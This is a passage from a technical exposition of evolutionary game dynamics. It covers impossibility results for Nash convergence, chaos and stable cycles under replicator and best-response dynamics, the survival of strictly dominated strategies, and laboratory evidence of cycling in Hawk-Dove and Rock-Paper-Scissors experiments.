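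The same distinction limits what the theorem proves about the Kohlberg-Mertens game. One possible dynamic picks an equilibrium and moves every state straight toward it, at a speed proportional to the total amount players could gain by choosing best responses. Each path stops at the first equilibrium it meets, so every path converges to an equilibrium in every game. In the Kohlberg-Mertens game, some paths lead from one part of the loop to another, so the dynamic is not Nash convergent. The theorem rules out a common Lyapunov function for the whole set of equilibria, but it does not prove that some path fails to reach an equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues' informal summary, that dynamics fail to converge from certain starting points, is stronger than the theorem.

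An earlier version, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022), used an even stricter definition of convergence based on *chain recurrence*. A state is chain recurrent if a path can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. The definition required the chain recurrent states to be exactly the Nash equilibria. In the disc example, every state is chain recurrent.

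| Result | Conditions on the dynamic | Game | What the result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofbauer and Sandholm | Lipschitz continuity, positive correlation, Nash stationarity | Hypnodisk: one population, three strategies | Convergence from any state except the equilibrium |
| Hart and Mas-Colell | Smoothness, uncoupledness, Nash stationarity, hyperbolic equilibrium | Mismatching Pennies: three populations | Convergence from almost all states |
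| Milionis and colleagues | Continuity, equilibria are rest points | Kohlberg-Mertens: two players, a loop of equilibria | A Lyapunov function for the set of equilibria |

### Isolated and approximate equilibria

The Kohlberg-Mertens game is degenerate, and almost any small change in its payoffs breaks the loop into isolated equilibria. In nondegenerate games, the dynamic that moves straight toward a chosen equilibrium is Nash convergent, and the distance to that equilibrium serves as V. But this dynamic is a poor model of behavior, because people may move toward strategies that earn less and someone has to find the equilibrium in advance. Finding an equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems for which no efficient algorithm is known.

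Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, conjecture that this difficulty is unavoidable. They argue that if a computer could efficiently evaluate the rules of a Nash convergent dynamic for nondegenerate games at each state, then every problem in PPAD would have an efficient algorithm. They confirm that for three families of dynamics, efficient rules would have similarly unlikely consequences, but the general conjecture remains open.

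The impossibility result also extends to approximate equilibria, where each player's payoff is within ε of the best available. For small ε, the approximate equilibria of the Kohlberg-Mertens game form a thickened loop, and small changes in payoffs leave its hole intact. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the argument works up to ε of about 0.09, so it covers a set of games with positive volume, not just a single degenerate example. However, Milionis and colleagues have to assume that every approximate equilibrium is a rest point. Most of the dynamics in the previous sections violate this assumption, because people keep switching as long as they can gain anything.

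### Chaos with four strategies

A cycle is at least predictable once the population has settled into it. Chaotic motion is not, because paths that start close together separate at an exponential rate. In 1980 Arneodo, Coullet and Tresser found chaos in the Lotka-Volterra equations for three species, which correspond to the replicator dynamic with four strategies. Brian Skyrms brought the example into game theory in 1992. Sandholm uses these payoffs:

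| | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 | against 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0 | −12 | 0 | 22 |
| Strategy 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Strategy 3 | −21 | −4 | 0 | 35 |
| Strategy 4 | 10 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

Each row of the payoff matrix sums to 10, so all strategies earn 2.5 at the even mix, which is the only interior equilibrium. The eigenvalues there are about −3.18 and 0.34 ± 1.98i. Nearby paths quickly approach a surface and spiral outward along it, roughly tripling their distance from the equilibrium with each turn. Farther out, they turn back toward the middle.

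Sandholm follows a path that starts at (0.24, 0.26, 0.25, 0.25). On each circuit, the share of strategy 3 falls close to zero. It then peaks above 0.6 on some circuits, below 0.4 on others, and sometimes in between. Tiny differences in the state determine how high it rises, so knowing the population's past approximately does little to help predict the next circuit.

A single population with three strategies and a smooth dynamic cannot be chaotic. Its state moves in a triangle, and because paths cannot cross, a path that starts inside a closed orbit stays inside it. By the Poincaré-Bendixson theorem, a path can approach only rest points, a closed orbit, or a set of rest points and the paths connecting them, such as a heteroclinic cycle. With four strategies, the state moves in three dimensions, where a path can pass over or under its earlier course without crossing it, so chaos is possible.

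Whether chaos is possible depends on the dimension of the state space, not the number of strategies. Two populations with three strategies each have a four-dimensional state space, and the replicator dynamic can be chaotic in quite simple games of this kind. Milionis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Andrade and coauthors that replicator paths in two-player games can be arbitrarily complex.

The exclusion of chaos also depends on continuous time, because a population that revises in discrete steps can jump across its earlier path. *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics* (Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, 2025) compares three discrete models, including one based on pairwise proportional imitation, that all approach the replicator dynamic as the steps shrink. With larger steps, the models can behave very differently from each other, even in symmetric games with two strategies.

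### Computing stable cycles

*Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a test for which cycles a population could settle into. The test applies to games between any number of separate players, under both the best response and replicator dynamics.

The nodes of a *preference graph* are the combinations of pure strategies. An arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can make the switch without lowering their payoff. Under the best response dynamic, play moves along these arrows, so any repeating pattern of play corresponds to a closed walk in the graph. One can test whether a given closed walk is *stable*, meaning that play from an open set of starting states follows it forever and approaches the same limiting pattern.

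The method tracks the total payoff each strategy would have earned so far. Between two switches of best response, these totals grow at constant rates, so a matrix gives their values at the next switch. Multiplying the matrices along the walk gives the change over a full lap. For the walk to be stable, this product must have a real eigenvalue greater than 1 and larger in absolute value than all the others. Its eigenvector must also reproduce the walk's sequence of best responses, with a positive time at each step. The computation takes polynomial time in the length of the walk.

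A one-population version of the calculation shows where the eigenvalue comes from. In bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1 and l = 2, suppose Rock's total has just caught up with Scissors' and Paper's is behind by d. While everyone plays Rock, Paper gains 1 per unit of time, so it catches up after time d. By then, Scissors is behind by 2d, and it takes time 2d to catch up while everyone plays Paper. Each stay is therefore twice as long as the one before, so the eigenvalue for a lap of three stays is 2³ = 8. In Mismatching Pennies, a lap has six stays, each 1.618 times as long as the one before, so the eigenvalue is about 17.9.

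Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a walk is stable under the best response dynamic if and only if it is stable under the replicator dynamic. When the strategies' totals are far apart, replicator players put almost all their weight on the strategy with the highest total, so the two dynamics nearly coincide except around switches from one strategy to another.

They also give a sufficient condition for stability that requires no eigenvalues. If the walk is a cycle of more than four steps and no arrow leads out of it, it is stable and forms an attractor of the replicator dynamic. In Mismatching Pennies, all three players want to switch when they show the same side. In each of the other six combinations, exactly one player can gain by switching, and that switch leads to the next of the six, so no arrow leads out of the cycle. Shapley's game has a similar cycle of six combinations. In both games,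 the cycle's stability depends only on who gains from which switch, not on how much they gain.

Four-step cycles behave differently. They involve two players with two strategies each, as in Matching Pennies, and the largest eigenvalues have size 1. Play can repeat the same sequence forever, but infinitely many orbits lie nearby and none attracts the others.

The test checks a proposed cycle. Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how hard it is to find a stable cycle or to determine whether a game has one. They also conjecture that in two-player games, the players take turns switching on every stable cycle.

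### What time averages still tell

Under the replicator dynamic, the population's long-run average can match the equilibrium even if the population never settles, as in standard Rock-Paper-Scissors. Likewise, if a chaotic path in the four-strategy game stayed at least a fixed distance from the edges, the average share of each strategy would tend to 1/4.

Similarly, when fictitious play settles into a four-step cycle, the average of past choices converges to an equilibrium. Ulrich Berger proved in 2005 that in games where one player has only two strategies, almost every path ends at a pure equilibrium or in such a cycle. But Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström showed that in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the average does not converge if play follows a longer cycle.

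Time averages under the replicator dynamic in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors never settle either, but they follow a regular path. With w = 1 and l = 2, each stay near a corner is twice as long as the last. At the end of a long stay at all-Paper, that stay makes up 1/2 of the time so far, the stay at all-Rock before it 1/4, and the stay at all-Scissors before that 1/8. Summing the series for each corner gives average shares of 2/7 for Rock, 4/7 for Paper and 1/7 for Scissors, which is a corner of the Shapley triangle.

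During the next stay, at all-Scissors, the running average moves straight toward that corner, just as the population does under the best response dynamic. The average therefore follows the Shapley triangle forever, with each lap taking eight times as long as the last. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer proved that it approaches the triangle, and Hofbauer, Sylvain Sorin and Yannick Viossat later linked replicator averages to the best response dynamic in general.

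Under the best response dynamic, the population circles the triangle at a steady pace, so its long-run average converges. Michel Benaïm, Hofbauer and Ed Hopkins proposed this average as a prediction and called it the *TASP*, for time average of the Shapley polygon. It also describes the average behavior of people who learn by fictitious play but give more weight to recent observations. If they weight all observations equally, their average keeps circling.

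In the symmetric bad game, the TASP is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the same as the equilibrium. Multiplying all of Rock's payoffs by ten moves the equilibrium to about (0.35, 0.23, 0.41), because the three payoffs have to be equal there. The TASP does not move. The Shapley triangle depends only on where the highest payoff is zero, and multiplying Rock's payoffs by a positive number does not change that, so Rock, Paper and Scissors still take equal turns as the target. The equilibrium therefore underestimates the average use of Paper by about ten percentage points.

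Even when the average state equals the equilibrium, the average payoff can differ from the equilibrium payoff. In the symmetric bad game, people on the Shapley triangle earn about −0.31 on average, compared with −0.33 at the equilibrium. Under the replicator dynamic, the population spends nearly all its time close to a corner, where almost every match is a tie, so its average payoff tends to zero. Robert Kleinberg and coauthors found a larger effect in a family of games related to Mismatching Pennies, where payoffs on the cycle can be much higher than at the equilibrium.

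## The fate of strictly dominated strategies

No reasonable dynamic leads to equilibrium in every game, but we can ask whether evolution at least removes strategies that are always worse than another. Strategy j *strictly dominates* strategy i if j earns more than i at every population state. No Nash equilibrium uses a strictly dominated strategy, so i disappears whenever the population converges to an equilibrium. The outcome is less obvious if the population never settles, because a dominated strategy can still earn more than the average and grow for a while.

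### Domination by a pure strategy

Under a payoff monotonic dynamic, strategies with higher payoffs have higher growth rates, so the dominating strategy j always grows faster than i. The difference between their growth rates is continuous and the simplex is closed and bounded, so this difference has a positive minimum ε. Therefore

d/dt log(xᵢ/xⱼ) = gᵢ − gⱼ ≤ −ε.

If strategy j strictly dominates strategy i, the ratio of their population shares, xᵢ/xⱼ, falls at least as fast as e^(−εt) for some ε > 0. Since xⱼ cannot exceed one, xᵢ tends to zero. Ethan Akin proved this for the replicator dynamic in 1980, and Nachbar extended it to payoff monotonic dynamics in 1990. The argument works whether the population converges, cycles or moves chaotically, but j must be present at the start.

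Under the replicator dynamic, the ratio of strategy i's population share to strategy j's shrinks at a proportional rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. If i always earns 0.1 less than j, the ratio halves about every 6.9 units of time.

Elimination can also proceed in rounds. In the game with payoff rows (3, 1, 6), (0, 0, 4) and (1, 2, 5), strategy 1 dominates strategy 2 but not strategy 3, which does better against strategy 2. The payoff advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 3 is 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃, which is negative when strategy 2 is common, so strategy 3 may gain on strategy 1 at first. But once x₂ falls below 1/4, the advantage is at least 1/2, and strategy 3 dies out too. Samuelson and Zhang proved the general result for payoff monotonic dynamics. Weibull points out that, under the replicator dynamic, the population ends up behaving as if everyone were rational, believed others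 to be rational, and so on.

He also describes a thought experiment from his work with Banerjee in which this conclusion seems to fail. Some people are added to the game who recognize what their opponent will play and choose the best reply. They play strategy 3 against users of strategy 2, who then earn 4, and strategy 1 against each other. Under the replicator dynamic, the population can settle with two thirds recognizing opponents and one third using strategy 2, which is dominated in the original game. The elimination theorem still holds, because recognizing opponents is a fourth strategy, and strategy 2 is not dominated in the enlarged game. If people can also imitate the outward signs of strategy 2 while choosing best replies, and every such combination is present at the start, the use of strategy 2 dies out.

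### Weak domination

A strategy is *weakly* dominated if another never earns less and sometimes earns more. Weibull shows that under the replicator dynamic, either the weakly dominated strategy dies out or the opponents' strategies against which it does worse die out.

The second possibility occurs in the game with payoff rows (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Strategy 2 earns less than strategy 1 only against strategy 3, which is strictly dominated and disappears. If all three strategies start with equal shares, strategy 2 grows from a third of the population to about 39 percent.

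### Domination by a mixed strategy

Payoff monotonicity does not guarantee that a strategy will be eliminated if only a mixed strategy strictly dominates it. Eddie Dekel and Suzanne Scotchmer constructed the standard example in 1992 by adding a fourth strategy to good Rock-Paper-Scissors.

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors | against Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.1 |
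| Paper | 2.35 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Scissors | 0 | 2.35 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

An even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors earns about 1.117 against each of those three strategies and 0.1 against the fourth. This is more than the fourth strategy earns in each case, so the mix dominates it, though no pure strategy does. When almost everyone plays Rock, the average payoff is close to 1, so the fourth strategy earns more than average and its share of the population grows.

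The continuous-time replicator dynamic eliminates a fourth strategy added to Rock-Paper-Scissors if an equal mix of the other three strictly dominates it. Dekel and Scotchmer showed that such a strategy can survive in discrete time, when each generation's shares are proportional to the previous generation's shares times their payoffs. Growth then compounds, so the fourth strategy's payoff must be compared with the geometric mean of the other three payoffs instead of their arithmetic mean. When 80 percent of the population plays Rock, 10 percent Paper and 10 percent Scissors, these strategies earn 1.035, 1.98 and 0.335 respectively. Their geometric mean is only 0.88, while the fourth strategy earns 1.1. The discrete steps also move the population outward toward states like this one.

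Antonio Cabrales and Joel Sobel showed that strictly dominated strategies are again eliminated when the steps are smaller. In this game, adding a background payoff of 27 to every entry makes the steps small enough, because the geometric mean then stays above the fourth strategy's payoff at every state.

Jonas Björnerstedt found that the fourth strategy can also survive in continuous time. In his example, almost everyone who reviews their strategy is using the one with the lowest payoff, and they copy a random member of the population. At the state above, that strategy is Scissors. In the limiting case where nobody else reviews, Scissors shrinks at the rate 0.9 while every other strategy grows at the rate 0.1. Paper's high payoff doesn't make it grow any faster, so it doesn't offset the losses of Scissors. The growth rates of Rock, Paper and Scissors average −0.23, so the fourth strategy gains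 on the mix that dominates it.

The fourth strategy has the lowest payoff only when the other three are almost equally common. Björnerstedt's dynamic drives the population away from such states, so the fourth strategy keeps recovering. If other people review at small rates that decrease with their payoffs, the dynamic is payoff monotonic and the fourth strategy still survives.

### Why convexity restores elimination

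Under a convex monotonic dynamic, a mix that earns more than a pure strategy must also have a higher growth rate. Suppose that a mix y dominates strategy k. The quantity

log xₖ − Σ yᵢ log xᵢ

then changes at the rate gₖ − y·g, which is at most some −ε < 0. The quantity falls without limit. Because the logarithm of a share is never positive, log xₖ is no greater than this quantity, so xₖ tends to zero.

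Hofbauer and Weibull studied dynamics in which a strategy's growth rate is a function f of its payoff, minus the population average of f. They proved that strictly dominated pure strategies always die out if f is convex. If f is not convex, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from a large set of starting states. Dominated pure strategies therefore always die out when agents copy successful strategies at the rate e^F, where F is the payoff. They can survive when dissatisfied agents review their own strategies at the rate e^(−F), because f is then −e^(−F), which is not convex.

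Viossat uses a simple construction to show why a convex f is needed. Suppose a population faces an opponent who alternates between two actions. Strategy 1 earns 1 against the first action and 9 against the second, strategy 2 earns 9 and 1, and strategy 3 always earns 4.9. An even mix of the first two always earns 5 and so dominates strategy 3. But if f is the square root, the growth rates of the first two average (1 + 3)/2 = 2 before the population average is subtracted, while strategy 3's is 2.21. With regular alternation, neither of the first two strategies can gain a lasting lead, and strategy 3 takes over the whole population.

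Viossat proves that a concave f instead eliminates mixes dominated by a pure strategy, meaning that eventually at least one strategy in the mix is rare at any given time. So concave dynamics can rule out combinations of strategies even when they fail to eliminate a pure strategy dominated by a mix. The replicator dynamic has a linear f, which is both convex and concave, so it eliminates both kinds of dominated strategy.

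### Survival when people can find unused strategies

The best response dynamic eliminates strictly dominated strategies because nobody switches to them. In contrast, the BNN and Smith dynamics can preserve a strategy even if another pure strategy dominates it. Ulrich Berger and Hofbauer found an example for the BNN dynamic in 2006, and Hofbauer and Sandholm extended it to every dynamic that satisfies continuity, positive correlation, Nash stationarity and *innovation*. Innovation requires an unused best response to start growing at any state that is not an equilibrium.

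For each such dynamic, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting states. This result covers the BNN, Smith and hybrid dynamics. It does not cover pure imitation, which violates both innovation and Nash stationarity, or best response, which violates continuity.

The construction starts with a game in which the population cycles and adds an exact copy of one strategy, called a *twin*. Reducing the twin's payoff by d at every state turns the twin into a *feeble twin*, which the original strategy strictly dominates. Hofbauer and Sandholm use the hypnodisk game for the general theorem, but bad Rock-Paper-Scissors is enough for the BNN and Smith dynamics.

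Let w = 1 and l = 2, and add a twin of Scissors. When d = 0, the BNN and Smith protocols send people to Scissors and its twin at equal rates, regardless of how many already use each. People leave both strategies at the same rate per person, so the more common strategy loses more people and the two shares tend to become equal. On the cycle, each strategy has half of their combined share. A small penalty d changes the motion only slightly, so an attracting cycle remains nearby and the twin survives on it.

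The table shows growth rates when 20 percent of the population plays Rock, 50 percent Paper, 28 percent Scissors and 2 percent the feeble twin, with d = 0.3. The payoffs to these four strategies are, in order, −0.7, −0.4, 0.1 and −0.2.

| Dynamic | Growth rate of Scissors | Growth rate of the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| BNN | 0.95 | 5.3 |
| Smith | 1.49 | 9.7 |

Under the Smith dynamic, the twin gains 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 from Rock and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 from Paper, and loses 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 to Scissors. The inflow does not depend on how many people already use the twin, so it is very large relative to the twin's 2 percent share. Under the replicator dynamic, the inflow shrinks with the twin's share, and the twin's growth rate is always 0.3 lower than that of Scissors.

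The theorem does not show how large the penalty can be, so Hofbauer and Sandholm computed the limit cycles for different penalties. For each level of the twin's share, the table gives the largest penalty at which the share keeps returning to that level or higher.

| Share the twin keeps reaching | Largest d under Smith | Largest d under BNN |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| 5 percent | 0.47 | 0.19 |
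| 1 percent | 0.66 | 0.22 |

These penalties are large in a game where a win earns 1. The twin does better under the Smith dynamic than under the BNN dynamic because people compare it only with their current strategy. Someone who earns −0.7 from Rock may switch to a twin that earns −0.2, even though Scissors earns 0.1. Under the BNN dynamic, the twin attracts people only when it earns more than the population average.

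For the general theorem, Hofbauer and Sandholm cannot assume that people treat the twins equally, so they rely on innovation. If the twin could die out in the hypnodisk game, there would be a closed orbit on which no one plays it. This orbit must pass through states where the original strategy is a best response. When d = 0, the twin is also a best response there, so by innovation its share must start to grow. This contradicts its absence from the orbit.

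### Why the population has to keep cycling

Under these conditions, a dominated strategy can survive only if the population never settles. If a path converged, its limit would be a Nash equilibrium, where no one plays the twin. On a cycle, Rock and Paper repeatedly earn less than the twin, and players using them switch to it.

If the game is changed to good or standard Rock-Paper-Scissors, the Smith dynamic converges to the even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors for every d > 0, and the twin's share tends to zero. The penalty d is a constant, so it does not affect whether the game is contractive.

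Logit choice is an exception because its rest points are not exact Nash equilibria. A revising agent chooses the twin e^(−d/η) times as often as Scissors, so the ratio of the twin's share to that of Scissors converges to this factor whether or not the population cycles. With η = 0.1, the ratio approaches 0.37 for d = 0.1 and 0.045 for d = 0.31. Hofbauer and Sandholm find that when the noise is low and the penalty is much smaller than the noise, the twin's share repeatedly approaches 2/7, half the highest share of Scissors on the best response cycle (4/7).

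One objection is that people would stop using a strategy if they noticed it was dominated. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but argue that people in large, complicated games may not know the payoffs to every strategy at every state. Without that knowledge, they may be drawn to a strategy that currently pays better than their own, even if another strategy is always better.

### Why elimination by imitation is fragile

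Payoff monotonic imitation keeps the ratio of Scissors to an exact twin constant, whatever its initial value. Any penalty on the twin's payoff makes its share fall relative to that of Scissors. This result depends on strategies with equal payoffs having exactly equal growth rates, and a small change in behavior can break that equality.

Hofbauer and Sandholm combine 90 percent replicator motion with 10 percent Smith motion in a bad game with w = 1 and l = 1.1. With an exact twin, almost all paths approach a cycle on which Scissors and its twin are equally common. A slightly feeble twin survives near this cycle. The theorem would also apply with much less search, but the twin might then be very rare. If search has a small weight ε, it adds recruits to the twin at a rate proportional to ε, while imitation reduces the twin's share relative to Scissors at a rate of about d, so the twin's share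 is roughly proportional to ε/d.

The projection dynamic shares inflow-outflow symmetry with the replicator dynamic, so dominated strategies lose ground in the interior of the simplex. They can still survive because the projection dynamic behaves differently at the boundary.

### Survival under imitation itself

Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that dominated strategies can survive even when people only copy strategies already in use, if the chance of considering a strategy can differ from the share of people using it.

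In one imitation protocol, people already know their own strategy, so they try up to m times to meet someone who uses a different one. Users of common strategies need more attempts on average, so the extra attempts increase their chance of finding an alternative more. This gives rare strategies an advantage, because their users are relatively less likely to leave.

Suppose that two strategies always earn u₁ and u₂, with u₁ > u₂ > 0, and that people copy an alternative at a rate equal to its payoff. With m = 2, the flows between them balance when

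u₂(1 + x₁) = u₁(1 + x₂).

If u₂ is 80 percent of u₁, the share of the population playing the dominated strategy settles at one third. The strategy survives whenever u₂ is more than half of u₁, or more than u₁/m for general m. Its survival doesn't require cycling here, because people keep switching in both directions at the rest point, which is not a Nash equilibrium.

If people copy only strategies that earn more than their own, a dominated strategy cannot survive in a two-strategy game, since nobody switches to it. Mertikopoulos and Viossat therefore return to the hypnodisk game with a feeble twin and prove that the twin can survive there if the protocol favors rare strategies. By moving the equilibrium of the underlying game, they can keep the twin's share above any chosen level below one half. In simulations with m = 4, a feeble twin also survives in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors with w = 1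 and l = 2, at penalties of 0.04 and 0.08.

The fluctuation can also come from an outside source instead of a cycle. In another simulation with m = 4, an opponent alternates between two actions and a population chooses among three strategies, one of which strictly dominates another. The dominated strategy averages about 20 percent of the population when the penalty is 0.05 and about 10 percent when it is 0.1.

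A bias toward common strategies can have an even stronger effect. If people consider the strategy used by most of the people they meet, a dominated strategy that starts out more common than its twin can stay more common. In suitable versions of the hypnodisk game, its share can stay arbitrarily close to one. This outcome depends on the starting state, whereas a bias toward rare strategies preserves the dominated strategy from most starting states.

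## Laboratory and field evidence of cycling

Experimenters can set a game's payoffs and matching, but not the rules players use to revise their strategies. Laboratory tests are therefore clearest for predictions that hold under many such rules.

### Hawk-Dove with one and two populations

If the strategy that earns more always spreads, a single population playing Hawk-Dove should settle at a mix of the two strategies, while two populations that play only each other should almost always end up with one all Hawks and the other all Doves. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested both predictions. In its game, a Hawk earns 0 against a Hawk and 15 against a Dove, while a Dove earns 3 against a Hawk and 9 against a Dove. This is Weibull's example with every payoff tripled and then raised by 3, so the mixed equilibrium is again two thirds Hawks.

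The experiment had eight sessions, all but one with 12 people. In ten two-minute periods everyone played everyone else, and in another ten the group was split in half and each person played only the people in the other half. People could switch strategies at any time and saw their own payoff and their opponents' average choices and payoffs. Nobody told them which matching was in use.

In one population, the Hawk share reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. In two populations, the gap between the two halves' Hawk shares grew to about 60 percentage points by the end of a period, with one or two Hawks left in the mostly Dove half and about one Dove in the mostly Hawk half. In the one-population periods, the gap was about 23 points, close to the 21 that chance alone would produce. The same people therefore stayed near the mixed equilibrium or moved away from it depending only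 on who played whom.

The two-population periods also test the replicator dynamic, under which the population that starts with more Hawks should become the Hawks. The computer reset everyone's strategy at random before each period. When this put one population above two thirds Hawks and the other below, the starting state affected the outcome. The population that had been the Hawks in the previous period became the Hawks again about 90 percent of the time if it started above two thirds, and about half the time if it started below. When both populations started on the same side of two thirds, Oprea and colleagues detected no effect of which had more Hawks. The data therefore support the broad class of dynamics in which better strategies gain, but not the replicator dynamic's more specific prediction.

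### Distance from equilibrium

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, compared three versions of that game. A loss paid 0, a tie 1 and a win a, where a was 1.1, 2 or 4. Relative to a tie, a win adds w = a − 1 and a loss subtracts l = 1, so the three versions are a bad game (w = 0.1), the standard game (w = 1) and a good game (w = 3). In each of 30 sessions, 12 people played 100 rounds, each playing against all 11 others in every round. After each round they saw their own payoff and either the group's average payoff or the number of people using each strategy.

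The measure was how many people would have to switch to produce an even split of four, four and four. If everyone chose at random, a session's average would be about 1.91, with a 95 percent chance of falling between 1.70 and 2.11. Nine of the ten bad-game sessions were above this range. Of the 20 standard and good sessions, 19 were within it and one was below. The difference remained in the last 50 rounds, so slow learning at the start does not explain it.

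People can play this close to the center without choosing at random. Those who saw the average payoff were 14.1 percentage points more likely to repeat a strategy that had just earned more than average than one that had earned less. In these sessions, rounds with many Scissors players tended to come before rounds with many Rock players, even in the good game, a rotation that cannot be detected from distance to the center alone.

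### A test of the time average

Average play can also reveal instability if the cycle and the equilibrium have different averages. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2009) added a fourth strategy, Dumb, to Rock-Paper-Scissors. Dumb earns 90 against each of the other three strategies and 0 against itself, and the others earn 20 against it. Among themselves, the other three earn 120 for a win, 90 for a tie and 0 for a loss in the unstable game, and 150, 60 and 0 in the stable one. In the only equilibrium of each game, half the population plays Dumb. But the best response cycle in the unstable game never uses Dumb, so Dumb's share is zero in the TASP, the time average along that cycle.

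In each of 12 sessions, 12 people played 80 rounds in random pairs. They saw their opponent's choice, their own payoff and the group's distribution of choices. In half the sessions, each point was worth 2.5 times as much money as in the rest.

| Game | High stakes: share of Dumb | Low stakes: share of Dumb |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 26% | 37% |
| Stable | 38% | 42% |

Nash equilibrium predicts 50 percent in all four cells. Higher stakes moved play further from 50 percent, whereas logit equilibrium predicts that they bring it closer. The TASP correctly predicts which cell has the lowest share, though that share was far from zero and tended to rise during the sessions.

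The evidence on how people learned fits the theory less well. In the fitted models, people repeated strategies that had paid off for them and gave almost no weight to what other strategies would have earned. Fictitious play, from which the prediction comes, gives both equal weight. The estimated noise in their choices was also high enough that the logit dynamic would have converged even in the unstable game.

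### Cycles in continuous time

Cason, Friedman and Hopkins found no cycles in that experiment. In their next one, reported in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game* (2013), they let people adjust their strategies continuously. Each cell lists a strategy's payoffs against A, B and C, in that order.

| | Unstable game | Stable game |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60, 0, 66 | 36, 24, 66 |
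| B | 72, 60, 30 | 96, 36, 30 |
| C | 0, 72, 60 | 24, 96, 36 |

B beats A, C beats B and A beats C. The equilibrium in both games is (1/4, 1/4, 1/2), with a payoff of 48. In the unstable game, the wins give 12, 12 and 6 more than a tie, and the losses give 60, 60 and 30 less. In the stable game, the wins give 60, 60 and 30 more than a tie, and the losses give 12, 12 and 6 less.

Groups of eight played in 180-second periods. A colored map of the triangle showed the current payoff of every mix, and a graph showed the population's path so far. Moving from one corner to another took ten seconds in the slow condition and no noticeable time in the instant condition. In the two discrete conditions, each period consisted of 20 rounds, and people could choose any mix in one and only pure strategies in the other.

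To measure rotation, Cason and colleagues drew a line from the equilibrium to the edge of the triangle and counted how often the population crossed it in each direction. The index is the difference between the two counts divided by their sum, so it equals 1 if every crossing is in the predicted direction. Wang, Zhu and Xu (2013), in *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"*, found two errors in the counting. The table gives their corrected averages over six groups per condition.

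| Condition | Stable game | Unstable game |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, slow | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Continuous, instant | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Discrete, any mix | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Discrete, pure only | 0.13 | 0.79 |

All the index values differ significantly from zero except the two for the stable game in discrete time. In the slow condition, the population completed about eight or nine cycles per period. When the experimenters swapped the payoffs of A and B in the unstable game, the rotation reversed and the index was −0.93.

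In their comment, Wang and colleagues argue that cycles also exist in the two exceptional cases. When they move the end of the line from the equilibrium to a point near average play, both indices become significant, at 0.41 and 0.14. But they found these points by scanning the whole triangle, which makes a significant result easier to obtain, and the index of 0.14 reflects only 4.1 crossings in one direction against 3.3 in the other.

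The cycles in the stable game contradict the prediction of convergence. They were smaller than in the unstable game and usually shrank from period to period, but the population stayed about 0.1 from equilibrium. Cason and colleagues suggest that people adjusted in steps that were too large. If everyone revises at once, using logit choice based on the previous round, then in the linear approximation each round multiplies a small displacement by roughly 17/η, so the equilibrium is stable only if the noise level η exceeds about 17 payoff points. With continuous revision, it is stable at every noise level.

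Cycle size helps distinguish between the dynamics. In the unstable game, the observed cycles were significantly smaller than the Shapley triangle in every condition, so neither the best response dynamic nor the replicator dynamic, which moves out to the edges of the simplex, fits well. A noisy best response dynamic, such as logit with η between about 2 and 5, fits better because its cycles are smaller.

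Average play in the unstable game was closer to the TASP than to equilibrium. In the slow condition, the shares of A and B were 0.228 and 0.281, compared with 0.242 and 0.310 at the TASP and 0.25 each in equilibrium. With the payoffs of A and B swapped, their shares were 0.303 and 0.240, so the labels did not cause the difference. Average payoffs were 48.8 to 50.7 in the unstable games, compared with 51.1 on the Shapley triangle. In the stable game, they were 47.6 to 48.0.

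### Cycling with little information

Play can also cycle when people don't know what the population is doing. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014), 60 groups of six students played 300 rounds in random pairs. Each student saw only their own choice and payoff and their opponent's choice. Payoffs were again 0, 1 and a. Wang, Xu and Zhou measured cycling as the net number of laps the population made around the center.

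| a | Observed laps per 100 rounds | Laps implied by individual responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 |

The average was significantly positive at every value of a, and 48 of the 59 groups in the analysis rotated in the predicted direction. Rotation persisted in the second half. In groups of six, chance alone can keep a population circling a stable center, so this rotation does not prove that the center is unstable in the good games.

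The speed of rotation is harder to reconcile with the replicator dynamic. Under that dynamic, the speed near the center is proportional to w + l, which equals a here. Groups with a = 100 should therefore turn about 91 times as fast as groups with a = 1.1, but they turned no faster. Under Maynard Smith's adjusted dynamic, which divides by the average payoff, the speed would only about double, which is closer to the observed result.

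Individual choices are also evidence against simple imitation. After a win, people usually repeated their choice. After a loss, when a was at least 2, they were most likely to switch to the strategy that beats their opponent's last choice. A Rock player beaten by Paper tended to choose Scissors, whereas an imitator would have copied Paper. Both reactions move the population around the triangle in the same direction.

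The last column of the table comes from a model in which people choose according to whether they just won, tied or lost. The model's six response probabilities come from the same groups, so the close fit shows that such responses can account for the cycles. It does not show that the same probabilities would apply in another game.

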